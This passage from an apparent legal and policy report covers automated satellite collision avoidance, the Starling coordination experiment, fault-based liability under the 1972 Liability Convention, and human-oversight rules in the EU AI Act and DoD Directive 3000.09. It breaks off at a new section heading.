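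Coordination has improved somewhat. China began publishing daily orbital data for its space station in February 2022. Sayers (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that in October 2025 China worked with NASA for the first time to keep two satellites from colliding.

### A close pass in December 2025

On December 12, 2025, a satellite from a Chinese launch passed Starlink-6079 at a distance that SpaceX put at 200 meters. Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink, wrote that as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated with operators of existing satellites (Wall, 2025, *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*). The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it had picked its launch window to avoid known objects. It added that the approach, if confirmed, came nearly 48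 hours after the satellites had separated from the rocket, when the launch mission was long over. An executive at Emposat, which provided tracking and command services for nearly all the satellites on board, told Jiemian News that the 200-meter figure needed further verification (*Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*).

The December approach was a separate event from the 60-meter case that SpaceX used to promote Stargaze. Neither company's statement attributed the December approach to automated decisions. Nobody seems to have taken responsibility for preventing close approaches in the days between launch and routine operation. The rocket carried nine spacecraft, including satellites for the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Nepal, and SpaceX did not specify which one came close. Article IX requires consultation by the state that plans the activity or whose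 nationals plan it, so it may not have been obvious which government the United States should have contacted.

### How two automated satellites steer into each other

In both the Aeolus and OneWeb cases, one satellite stayed on its path while the other moved. Automated avoidance works well against debris for the same reason, since debris cannot change its plans. When both satellites are automated and plan only hours ahead, neither one necessarily stays put. With two invented satellites, A and B, from different constellations, a collision could develop like this:

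1. At noon, a military screening run finds that A and B will pass within 50 meters of each other at 19:30. Both operators receive the warning and upload it to their satellites.
2. A's software finds that if A climbs a little, it will pass 300 meters above B's published path. B's software makes the same calculation against A's published path and also chooses to climb.
3. Both satellites send their new plans to the ground, but the next screening run is at 20:00, so neither operator learns of the other's plan in time.
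4. At about 17:00, both satellites fire their thrusters.
5. At 19:30, they again pass within 50 meters of each other, or collide, 300 meters higher than before.

Both programs calculated correctly from the data they had, so better calculation would not help. Giving both constellations the same software could make matters worse, because the satellites would be more likely to move in the same direction.

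Agreeing in advance that only A will dodge does not fully solve the problem. While A plans its avoidance maneuver, B may be planning a routine maneuver to stay in its assigned position, and the two maneuvers can still bring the satellites together. Hejduk and colleagues called this "simply not resolvable" with the communications available in 2023. Their comparison to the 2009 collision of the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 is doubtful, because Cosmos 2251 was already defunct and could not maneuver.

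Controllers who maneuver satellites manually could make the same mistake if they never talked, but they usually have a day or more to notice it and can phone each other.

### One side moves and the other stays put

NASA and SpaceX addressed conjunctions between their fleets through a Space Act Agreement, a type of contract NASA makes with outside partners. According to Hejduk and colleagues, SpaceX takes responsibility for every avoidance maneuver, while NASA shares its planned maneuvers in its ephemerides at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them afterward. This gives the standard screening process time to finish and allows Starlink's software to treat a NASA spacecraft almost as if it were debris on a known path.

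The agreement restricts NASA's human controllers more than Starlink's software, which may still revise a satellite's plans. The controllers agree not to change their own plans at short notice, and in return they do not have to negotiate each conjunction. Hejduk and colleagues consider the arrangement effective but doubt that it would scale, because one company cannot take on all the maneuvers for several large automated constellations. If two operators each planned only a few hours ahead, neither could promise a fixed path for a whole day without losing much of the benefit of automation.

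An advance agreement on maneuvers can probably satisfy Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty where the article applies. The treaty requires "appropriate" consultations before an activity goes ahead, but it does not say that states must consult again for each maneuver. Two states, or two operators with their states' approval, could agree on who moves, how much notice they will give and whom to call when something goes wrong. Software could then apply the terms of that single consultation to thousands of maneuvers.

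ESA's arrangement with SpaceX is closer to international consultation than the NASA agreement, which is not international because both parties are American. After the Aeolus incident, ESA's director of operations said that ESA and SpaceX had found a bilateral "modus vivendi". But SpaceX is a company, and its private understandings do not automatically fulfil a duty that belongs to the United States. The American government would have a stronger claim to have consulted if it knew of the arrangement and had approved it.

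A standing agreement also covers only the situations its parties expected. If a satellite loses a thruster halfway through a maneuver, or has to cross the altitude of a crewed station, the general rule about which satellite moves may be wrong, and the states or operators would need to talk again.

### The Starling experiment

NASA's Starling mission consists of four small satellites that plan their own maneuvers. Their shared rocket was originally due to leave them at 550 kilometers, in the middle of the Starlink constellation, so NASA had to find a way for the two automated fleets to coordinate. NASA negotiated a somewhat higher orbit, but the satellites still had conjunctions with Starlink, mostly below the usual threshold for action. From the summer of 2021, NASA, SpaceX and the software supplier Emergent Space Technologies worked on an extension of the mission, called Starling 1.5, to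 test automated coordination.

Hejduk and colleagues published the design in 2023, before the test. At its center was a computer on the ground that would keep the latest ephemeris for every participating satellite. Each new ephemeris would go through screening against all the others, and the operators would get the results in less than a minute, compared with hours in the military process. An operator could submit a trajectory in any of three ways:

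| Submission | What the operator is telling the system | What happens after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | "I am exploring this path." | Only the submitting operator sees the results |
| Candidate-definitive | "I will fly this path if it is clear." | The path becomes official if no conjunction exceeds the operator's risk limit |
| Definitive | "I intend to fly this path." | The path becomes official, and both operators hear of any conjunction |

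If an official path produced a dangerous conjunction, the computer would enter it on a shared board. Every entry starts as "none", meaning neither operator has taken a position. An operator that marks the entry "claimed" commits to moving its satellite and submitting a new, safe path shortly, and the other operator should then avoid changing course. An operator can also mark the entry "refused", perhaps because its satellite has no working thruster, too little time remains, or it considers the risk acceptable.

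The board would interrupt the sequence of events that brought satellites A and B together. A's software would claim the conjunction at noon, B's software would keep B on its path, and A's new trajectory would go through screening within a minute. The software would settle which satellite moves, as OneWeb and SpaceX did by telephone. However, the board has no place for explanations or unusual requests. Both operators could also refuse to move, and people would then have to step in.

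The designers planned a nine-month test, from January to September 2024, with a lower threshold for action so that the satellites would practice on conjunctions that posed little danger. People would monitor the system and could halt it with kill switches (human on the loop). They would handle any serious conjunction, with Pc above roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, manually and outside the new system (human in the loop).

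The published results are much less detailed than the design. NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility through a screening service, then planned and executed a maneuver autonomously, "resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite". NASA and SpaceX designed the service together, and SpaceX built the version the satellites used, although the 2023 plan was for NASA to adapt its own drone-coordination software.

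NASA's account describes only this one maneuver and gives no totals for conjunctions, claims, refusals or failures. It does not mention whether anyone used a kill switch or how long the screening took in flight. The flight showed that the handover can work between two real fleets, but Starling, with four satellites and a cooperative partner, was about the easiest case two automated fleets could present. How often the handover fails is still unknown, as is what happens when dozens of operators with different software use the board together.

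### Why no central authority assigns the maneuvers

Hejduk and colleagues considered and rejected several versions of an authority that would direct satellites in orbit as an air traffic controller directs pilots. Such an authority might seem simpler than a board on which operators volunteer.

A rule requiring every operator to submit paths that are already clear would penalize operators who update their ephemerides often, as safety requires, and others could avoid maneuvers by updating late. Paths do not stay clear, because debris and satellites without thrusters drift into them and solar activity changes the drag on everything in low orbit. Whichever operator next updated its ephemeris would then find its path blocked and have to move.

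A central computer could instead decide which satellite should move, using details of each one's fuel, thrusters and mission. Operators would have to reveal those details, some of them commercially sensitive, and accept the computer's logic. Hejduk and colleagues thought this would be very difficult even within one country or region, and unrealistic internationally. Companies also make private arrangements, such as the one between SpaceX and OneWeb for satellites that climb through the Starlink constellation, and may change them from day to day, so a central authority would struggle to keep up.

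The authority also could not enforce its orders. If an operator ignored an instruction, or never received it because a ground station had failed, the other operator might wait for a maneuver that never came. On the voluntary board, the other operator can see that an entry still reads "none" and know to move. Regulators can examine the record afterwards.

Relying on operators to volunteer for maneuvers can also be unfair. If one operator must commit to a maneuver 24 hours ahead and another can decide 12 hours ahead, the faster one can wait until the slower one gives in. Better automation would let a company leave avoidance maneuvers to operators who still rely on people. Hejduk and colleagues leave it to licensing authorities to write guidance against this practice. It is also a good subject for consultation between states, since software that always waits for the other side to move is hard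 to reconcile with due regard for others' interests.

### Operators who do not share their plans

All of these arrangements depend on operators sharing where their satellites are going. In October 2026, SpaceX said that Starlink had encountered about 650 other maneuvering satellites that year and that only about half of their operators shared flight-path data, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Over six months, the company counted about 164,000 close approaches, or about 900 a day, within four hours of another satellite's unannounced maneuver. The report gives no distance for a close approach, so it is unclear how many were dangerous.

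Sayers reported that at a conference that month, Nicolls showed a chart of countries whose operators withhold ephemerides. Chinese and Russian organizations stood out, but some in the United States, Europe and Japan also failed to share. The figures come from SpaceX, which has an interest in getting others to use its platform. It expanded the platform for commercial operators in August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). A competitor or a foreign government may be reluctant to send its plans to SpaceX, however good the screening is. A neutral service, or several services that exchange data, would remove that objection.

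Some shared data are also wrong. SpaceX, quoted by Altagrove, complained that some ephemerides showed physically implausible paths for satellites in stable circular orbits, and that others diverged significantly from the satellites' actual paths. A false ephemeris presented as reliable may be worse for an automated system than none, because the system could steer a satellite into space that the ephemeris shows as empty.

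The Outer Space Treaty does not expressly require operators to share ephemerides. The closest provision is Article XI, under which states agree to inform the UN, the public and scientists of the nature and locations of their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves a state ample room to decline. The duty of due regard provides a better argument for sharing. An operator that knows a maneuver will take its satellite close to another can usually send a warning with little effort, and a state that lets its operators keep silent anyway is giving little weight to other states' interests. Military secrecy may justify some exceptions, but it hardly explains silence from the operator of a commercial internet constellation.

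Human approval would not fill this gap, because a controller who has not seen the other operator's plan has no more information about it than the software has, and has less time left once the satellite starts to move.

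## Fault when no person made the decision

When two automated satellites collide, their owners lose them and the debris endangers other spacecraft in nearby orbits. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, which state pays for a collision in orbit depends on fault.

### Two rules for damage

Under Article II of the Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight. The victim's state must show that the object caused the damage, but not that anybody made a mistake. Perry (2025), in *Liability For Space-Related Activities*, explains that the launching state can escape liability only by proving gross negligence or intent on the victim's side, which is difficult. *Closing Liability Loophole*, an article on cyberwarfare in space, criticizes the rule because it applies whatever the reason for the crash, even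 if a hostile power seized the satellite and crashed it. A state whose satellite crashed because of its own software would have a much weaker excuse than a state whose satellite was seized.

Article III covers damage elsewhere to another state's space object, or to people or property on board. The launching state is liable only if the damage is due to its own fault or that of "persons for whom it is responsible". *Whose Fault Is It?* (Chatzipanagiotis, 2020) explains the difference by who accepted the risk. People on the ground took no part in the activity, whereas two states with satellites in orbit have taken similar risks.

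Autonomy does not affect the liability rule for damage on the ground, which applies however the satellite came to fall. It makes the rule for damage in space harder to apply, because a claimant must show fault and there may be no controller whose command the claimant can criticize.

The Convention also leaves out many possible collisions because it does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals. For example, it would not help an American company whose satellite was hit by another American company's. Perry doubts that domestic law would cover these collisions, because courts may refuse to hear cases about events outside any country's territory.

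### One claim and one collision

States have made only one formal claim under the Convention. The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered reconnaissance satellite, in September 1977. It soon malfunctioned, and in January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories. The cleanup lasted until October and cost about C$14 million, according to *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025). Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, which covered only the additional costs that the crash had caused. In 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

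The case offers little guidance for a collision in orbit. The debris fell on land, so Canada did not need to prove fault. The two governments also settled, which left open whether cleanup costs count as damage under the Convention.

The best chance to test the rule for space came on February 10, 2009, when the defunct Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 hit Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, 776 kilometers above the Earth, according to *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris in Outer Space*. The United States could have argued that Russia was at fault for leaving a dead satellite in a busy orbit. Russia could have replied that only Iridium 33 was able to change course. But the American tracking system had not flagged the approach, which would have made it hard to blame Iridium for not moving its satellite out of the way.

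Neither government made a claim. Miller, in *Calling Space Traffic Control*, attributes this to the difficulty of proving negligence. The governments may also have been reluctant to set a precedent, since both had other dead satellites in orbit. No claims commission has decided what fault in orbit means, even for satellites that people control directly.

### The argument for a liability gap

Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021), in *Autonomous Space Objects and International Space Law*, warn that the lack of human control could create a liability gap, in which a satellite causes damage but no state has to pay. Taylor Wessing goes further and describes a "near-total erosion" of fault as a basis for liability in space. The argument has five steps:

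1. In orbit, a state pays only if it, or a person it answers for, was at fault.
2. Fault means a human failing, such as carelessness or an error of judgment.
3. Software chose the maneuver that caused the collision.
4. Nobody could have foreseen this choice, because the software learned its behavior from data.
5. Nobody was therefore at fault, and the victim's state recovers nothing.

The argument starts from a correct reading of Article III, but "persons" need not mean individual human beings. The Convention refers elsewhere to "persons, natural or juridical", and a company is a juridical person. A claimant could therefore show that the company as a whole was at fault without identifying the employee responsible.

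Fault also does not have to involve a state of mind. Chatzipanagiotis concludes that a launching state is at fault if it did not act reasonably and appropriately, given the circumstances, to prevent the damage. A commission could judge this by looking at the duty of due regard, national space laws, technical standards, voluntary guidelines and what other operators do. In *Space Liability*, by Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, Gabriele Redigonda similarly proposes using the UN's 2019 sustainability guidelines to measure a state's diligence. An operator that never screened its satellite's path for possible collisions would fall short of those guidelines regardless of anyone's state of mind.

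This approach works best for familiar tasks. The UN guidelines contain no accepted method for testing software that learns. Industry practice could help, although Chatzipanagiotis warns that competition may push companies toward practices that are not safe enough. For the newest systems, a commission would have few established practices to judge an operator by, so Taylor Wessing's concern carries more weight.

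It may be true that software chose the maneuver, but people made many earlier choices that could also amount to fault:

- **Design:** Engineers wrote the software as if every other object would stay on its path, though many of those objects are working satellites.
- **Testing:** The company never simulated an encounter with another satellite that also maneuvers by itself.
- **Thresholds:** To save fuel, the company set its satellites to move only when the collision probability exceeded 1 in 100.
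- **Deployment:** The company tested the software for a nearly empty orbit and then used it in a crowded one.
- **Failure to stop:** A controller learned that two maneuvers conflicted and had an hour to cancel one, but did nothing.

Failure to stop is the hardest of these to prove as fault, because a person who does nothing is usually at fault only if they had a duty to act. Miller wrote in 2017 that it was unclear whether international law obliged states to prevent collisions in space. A claimant would have a better case today against an American operator, because the FCC now requires its licensees to respond to conjunction warnings. Perry suggests that breaking such a rule could count as negligence, or at least as evidence of it.

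Foreseeability depends on whether an operator had to foresee the software's exact maneuver or only the risk of a collision. The operator may be unable to predict the maneuver, but a collision is the event that avoidance software is meant to prevent. Unpredictable behavior is also a foreseeable risk if the operator knows about it, and a reasonable operator would then limit what the software can do. Most of today's avoidance software follows fixed thresholds, which makes its behavior much more predictable and weakens the claim that nobody could have foreseen its choice.

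Some accidents would still involve no fault. A company might test its software thoroughly, limit it sensibly and monitor it, and still have an accident caused by a combination of events that no reasonable test would have included. The victim would recover nothing, but Article III has always left some losses with the victim, such as those caused when a thruster valve fails on a carefully built satellite. Learning software could make such losses more common, which is a good reason to reconsider the rule, but other accidents could still involve fault.

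Chatzipanagiotis proposes a minimum standard that would cover some of these cases. An AI system would be at fault if it caused damage that a reasonable person flying a conventional spacecraft would most likely have avoided. This would stop an operator from lowering its standard of care by replacing controllers with worse software. The comparison makes no sense for tasks that people cannot do, and the standard is too low for software that performs better than people. In those cases, Chatzipanagiotis would ask whether the operator took all reasonable measures against foreseeable damage.

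A more serious gap arises when a foreign supplier writes the software. Suppose an operator buys avoidance software from such a supplier, tests it competently and misses a defect that the supplier carelessly left in. The supplier was at fault, but the supplier's state did not launch the satellite. The launching state may argue that it is not responsible for a foreign supplier's fault. A commission could reject this defense because the operator chose the supplier and put its software in orbit, but the Convention does not settle the point.

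### Whether it matters who decided

Jesus Bernal, the space lawyer on the Kratos podcast, says that it makes "zero difference" legally whether a human or an algorithm made the decision. In Bernal's view, responsibility follows the activity and the space object. When there is no human command to examine, the question of fault turns to how the system was designed, deployed and supervised. Bernal would ask what the operator had optimized the system to do, and whether someone who knew the design could have anticipated the result.

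Whether a controller or software chose a maneuver affects how a claimant proves fault, although Bernal is right about damage on the ground and right that an operator cannot excuse itself for damage in orbit just by blaming the algorithm. A claimant can ask what a controller knew when sending the command, but if software chose the maneuver, the claimant may have to examine years of engineering, much of it confidential and some of it done by suppliers.

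Bernal also concedes that several autonomous systems could each behave as designed and still cause harm together, without anyone being negligent. The absence of a human decision could then matter a great deal, because two human controllers might have noticed the conflict in time.

### A collision under three standards

Suppose satellites A and B from the earlier example collide after both climb to avoid each other. They belong to companies in different countries. A was worth $10 million and B $40 million. A few days later, a fragment destroys satellite C, which belongs to a third country and was worth $30 million.

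Suppose also that an hour after the collision warning, A's controllers tried to call B's operator to agree on which satellite would move, but the listed telephone number was out of date. They let A's software go ahead anyway.

To assess negligence, a commission would ask whether each side created an unreasonable risk that it should have foreseen. A's controllers knew that B was a working satellite and that they could not tell what it would do. B's operator ran an automated satellite and had no one whom others could call about it. The commission might find the two sides equally to blame.

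For satellite C, Article IV of the Convention makes the states behind A and B jointly liable, and C's state may claim the full $30 million from either of them. The two states then divide the cost by their degree of fault, or equally if nobody can establish it. *Mega-constellations and International Law* (Byers and Boley, 2023) sets out this rule for knock-on collisions. Article III has no such formula for the damage to A and B, but a commission could reasonably use the same shares. If those shares are equal, each side would bear $40 million of the $80 million total.

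If the commission judged fault by best practice, the cost to A's side could be nothing or $40 million, depending on which voluntary document the commission chose. Under the UN's 2019 guidelines, it might find that both operators had assessed the conjunction and shared their paths, but that only B's operator had failed to keep its contact details current. If a working number would have prevented the collision, B's side would bear the whole $80 million. Under NASA's handbook, A's operator would also fall short, because its satellite flew a maneuver that nobody had screened, so A's side could bear $40 million.

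If the strict liability rule for damage on the ground also applied in space, each state would have to pay for the other's destroyed satellite. A's state would pay $40 million for B, B's state would pay $10 million for A, and each would pay $15 million for C. In total, A's state would pay more than twice as much as B's, only because B was the more expensive satellite.

| Result | A's side bears | B's side bears | C's side bears |
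|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, equal fault | $40 million | $40 million | Nothing |
| Best practice, only B at fault | Nothing | $80 million | Nothing |
| Strict liability | $55 million | $25 million | Nothing |
| No fault found | $10 million | $40 million | $30 million |

The last row is the strongest evidence for a liability gap, because C's owner did nothing to cause the collision and would receive nothing. Strict liability would protect C well, but it is a poor way to settle the losses between A and B, since both helped cause the collision.

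In every row, the payments are between states. Most spacefaring states have laws that let them recover some of the money from the company involved, according to Byers and Boley. But these laws often cap the company's share at the amount of its compulsory insurance, according to Perry, so taxpayers may have to pay the rest.

### Proving what happened

A claimant must prove that the fault caused the damage, which is complicated even in the simple collision between A and B. If only one satellite had maneuvered, they would have passed 300 meters apart, so the collision required both maneuvers. If neither had maneuvered, they would have passed within 50 meters of each other, perhaps without touching. Each state could therefore argue that the other's satellite should have stayed on its path.

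Investigators cannot reach the wreckage, and tracking data can show that a satellite changed course but not why. The best evidence would be the satellite's records, including the warnings it received, its software version and the other paths the software evaluated. An automated satellite can record all of this more completely than a human controller could remember it. But the records belong to the operator, and the Convention does not require the operator's state to hand them over.

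Moriba Jah, an aerospace engineer, argues in Aerospace America that incomplete evidence hinders claims about events in orbit more than a lack of law does. Jah cites China's complaint about Starlink satellites near its space station, where neither China nor the United States published evidence that others could check. Jah wants a shared pool of tracking data from many independent sources. That data would help show where satellites went, but a claimant would still need the operator's records to show why the software sent them there.

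The Convention also does not specify how certain a commission must be. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026), a post about debris by the law student Nigel Akilimali, argues for a balance of probabilities, under which the claimant must show that its account is more likely true than not. It adds that no institution exists to appoint neutral technical experts. That would be a serious problem in a dispute over learning software, because most people who understood the software would probably work for the operator or its supplier.

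Even a claimant with good evidence might not get paid. If negotiations don't settle the claim within a year, either state can ask for a three-member claims commission, but the commission's decision is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound by it.

### Liability and responsibility

A state may have broken the law even if it owes nothing for a collision. Chatzipanagiotis follows the UN's International Law Commission in distinguishing responsibility, which arises from an unlawful act, from liability, which can arise from lawful activities. A launching state must pay if its satellite falls on a house, even if the launch was entirely lawful. A state that licenses a constellation and then fails to supervise it breaches its duty under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, even if the satellites never hit anything.

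The two duties can also fall on different states. Byers and Boley point out that the launching states stay the same when an owner sells a satellite in orbit. If an automated satellite caused a collision after such a sale, the launching states could be liable for the damage, while the buyer's state might be responsible for failing to supervise the new operator.

Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden consider whether responsibility under Article VI could close the liability gap. It would help a claimant if the regulator had been careless, for example by licensing avoidance software without asking how the company had tested it. It would help less if the state had supervised well and the company had taken every reasonable precaution, because the claimant would then need to show that the satellite's conduct itself breached the treaty, perhaps by disregarding other states' interests. That would raise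 many of the same questions as proving fault.

### Proposals for reform

Calls for reform predate the current concern about AI. In *Fault Liability for Third Party Damage in Space*, Hertzfeld (2010) called for a new approach because the amount of debris and the technology for tracking it had changed so much since the 1960s. Li proposes three AI-specific changes to the Convention.

Li would make more parties liable by extending the term "launching state" to states that procure or control the AI in a spacecraft, and to private companies. This would close the gap over foreign suppliers. Li anticipates the objection that treaties bind states rather than companies, and replies that the law of the sea already forbids companies to claim parts of the seabed. But a ban on claiming territory is very different from a duty to pay for an accident. Joint liability for a whole collision could also ruin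 a small software supplier. States can already make operators repay them under national law, and operators can use contracts to recover money from suppliers.

Li would keep absolute liability for damage that AI-driven spacecraft cause on the ground only where nobody had properly certified the AI. If the launching state had certified it with due care, the victim would have to prove fault. Li would make this change only after certification standards were widely accepted. Li also argues that victims can now get much more information about space technology than they could in 1972.

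This is the weakest of the three proposals. Public information about rockets and satellites does not include a company's training data or decision records. Li also argues that AI decisions are hard to decipher, which would make it harder for people on the ground to prove fault. If a certified satellite crashed as Cosmos 954 did, a country with no part in the mission would have to investigate another country's software before it could recover its costs.

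**Standards of care for AI.** For collisions in space, Li wants agreed standards that become stricter as human control decreases. Commissions could use them to judge fault, and operators would know in advance what was expected of them. The levels of control would be as hard to define as those on the published autonomy scales, and standards fixed in a treaty could soon be out of date. Chatzipanagiotis prefers international rules, which could be non-binding, together with performance-based safety standards. States could adopt and revise these without amending the Convention.

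Other proposals would shift the burden of proof or remove the need for proof. Some commentators would make the launching state prove that it took proper care. This is attractive because the operator has the records, but Perry considers it politically unrealistic. It also works badly when two satellites damage each other. If neither side could prove its care, each would have to pay for the other's loss, as under strict liability.

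Bernal favors a guarantee fund that pays victims at once and leaves the question of blame for later. The owner of satellite C would benefit most. Perry discusses a similar fund for damage from unidentified debris and raises two objections: nobody can accurately estimate each operator's risk in advance, and operators who have already paid may take more risks. A fund that could reclaim money from careless operators would reduce the second problem, but it would then need the same evidence of fault as an ordinary claim.

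Operators could also insure their own satellites against collisions. This requires no treaty or proof of fault, but Perry objects that those who caused the damage would escape penalty. Taylor Wessing adds that insurers may charge very high premiums for highly autonomous missions, or refuse to cover them, while the meaning of fault remains unclear.

Li's standards of care would most directly affect the people who oversee satellites. The safeguards Li suggests for certification include a means of overriding certain autonomous decisions. If states accepted this as part of reasonable care in orbit, an operator could still fly a satellite without a human in the loop but would risk paying for any collision that a working override would have prevented.

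## Rules that name human oversight, and whether people can exercise it

Li's override for spacecraft is only a proposal, but some rules outside the space treaties already require human oversight or judgment. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain civilian systems, and a US Department of Defense directive requires human judgment over the use of force. A non-binding UN policy brief on AI in space from September 2025 also mentions human oversight, and the IISL working group adopts the idea from UNESCO's ethical guidelines on AI, which are also non-binding.

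### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the people assigned to this work must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
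- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state"

These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 therefore does not generally require a human in the loop. Lawmakers chose to require human approval of individual decisions only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

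For avoidance software, a "safe state" might mean that the software stops planning and the satellite stays on a path that has already passed screening.

### Whether the Act reaches satellites

The Act does not list satellites as high-risk. The law firm VdA points out that the Act does not include space systems in critical infrastructure. Via Satellite (2024) also concluded that the Act does not cover AI safety components in satellite systems, but described the question as open to discussion. It remains open for one group, operators that sell communications to the public.

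Under the EU AI Act, AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in certain critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure. The Act takes its meaning of digital infrastructure from an EU directive on protecting essential services. That directive lists space as a separate sector, which this part of the Act does not cover. The space sector includes only facilities on the ground, and it excludes providers of public communications networks, which belong to digital infrastructure. This part of the Act could therefore apply to a company that sells satellite internet, but not to one that photographs the Earth.

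According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), an EU member state must also have formally identified the company as a critical entity. The software must also have a safety function. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that this means the software is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that only improves performance does not qualify. Collision avoidance software fits this definition well because it is meant to keep a satellite from being destroyed, but software that keeps a satellite in its assigned box probably does not.

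The Commission's examples suggest that software is less likely to count as high-risk if it only gives advice. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI system that warns a power grid's control center of a coming outage as not high-risk, partly because it does not act by itself. By analogy, Article 14 might cover software that flies an avoidance maneuver but not software that recommends one to a controller. This would be awkward, because Article 14's warning about automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that make recommendations to people. However, none of the examples concerns space, and the guidelines are still a draft.

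AI can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The law firm Fieldfisher suggested in *EU adopts new AI Act* that the Act might reach satellites and ground stations as radio equipment, launch vehicles through aviation rules, and ground equipment as machinery. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this applies only if the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product needs an outside assessment. Avoidance software protects the whole satellite and has little to do with the safety of its radio. The 2026 amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly, and the Commission must instead write similar requirements into the machinery rules. Aviation regulators need only take the Act's requirements into account when they write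 their own.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk obligations were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the amendment, published nine days before that date, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Decisions without deciders*, an opinion article in The Space Review, incorrectly states that they took full effect on the original date. A system already on the market when the obligations start to apply is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterward, so retraining a constellation's avoidance software might bring it under the rules.

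### The Pentagon's directive

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The main US rule for autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must normally review these weapons before development and again before use, but some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a crewed base or ship against a sudden attack. A commander can therefore exercise the human judgment when deciding to switch the weapon on, knowing how it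 behaves and where it will operate.

*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the department's definitions. The definitions matter in orbit because many military satellites are not weapons, and the directive excludes unarmed platforms. If an unarmed early-warning satellite autonomously dodged another country's approaching spacecraft, the directive would not apply, even if that country interpreted the maneuver as preparation for an attack.

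*Decisions without deciders* identifies another omission in the directive, which covers the use of force but not the allocation of satellite services. In a crisis, software may allocate bandwidth and satellite images and select whose service slows down first. These choices can determine which military unit stays connected or whether a hospital's network keeps working, although they look like ordinary engineering settings.

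The article proposes that such systems record their observations and confidence levels, the options they compared and the score for each, and the model version in use. This would help investigators tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad data. But nobody can use a record read the next day to restore a hospital's connection during the crisis, so it supports accountability more than oversight.

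### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners who want new rules on autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control". The term has no agreed definition, but in most versions a person who understands the weapon and the circumstances makes a deliberate decision to use force, can still intervene, and is accountable for the result.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it. On this account, an avoidance system could be under meaningful human control with nobody watching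 it, if its designers understood it and it reliably gave way to crewed spacecraft. A controller who approved every plan without understanding any of them would not provide meaningful control.

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a path toward a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

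Private companies complicate the rules on weapons in space. Massingham and Stephens explain in *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war* that a state is normally responsible for a private group's use of force only if it had "effective control" over the group. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty sets a much lower threshold for holding states responsible for their companies' space activities. Read literally, it could mean that a company's malfunctioning satellite draws its state into an armed conflict that nobody intended.

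Massingham and Stephens think this would be bad policy, and they see a possible way to avoid it because the law of armed conflict does not apply to situations that result from a mistake. It is less clear whether a state that launched a system without a failsafe could call the damage a mistake. They found no state practice on the question and recommend that states examine autonomous systems closely before launch, much as the law of war requires for new weapons. Their worry is serious, but the literal reading goes too far, because Article VI makes a state responsible for keeping national activities within the treaty, and a state can fail in that duty without having used force against anyone.

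### What a person needs in order to oversee

Both the AI Act and the directive assume that people can do the job once someone gives it to them. To oversee an automated system, a person needs:

- **information** about what the system is doing and why, including what it may have missed
- **time** to understand the situation and act before the result is fixed
- **competence** to recognize a bad decision
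- **attention**, which must last through long periods when nothing goes wrong
- **power to act**, meaning both the authority to intervene and a working way to do it

Article 14 covers most of these but does not mention time. One could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" without enough time. The Act's rule of proportionality could also support the opposite argument, that a very fast system calls for less human intervention.

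### An interceptor with seconds to fire

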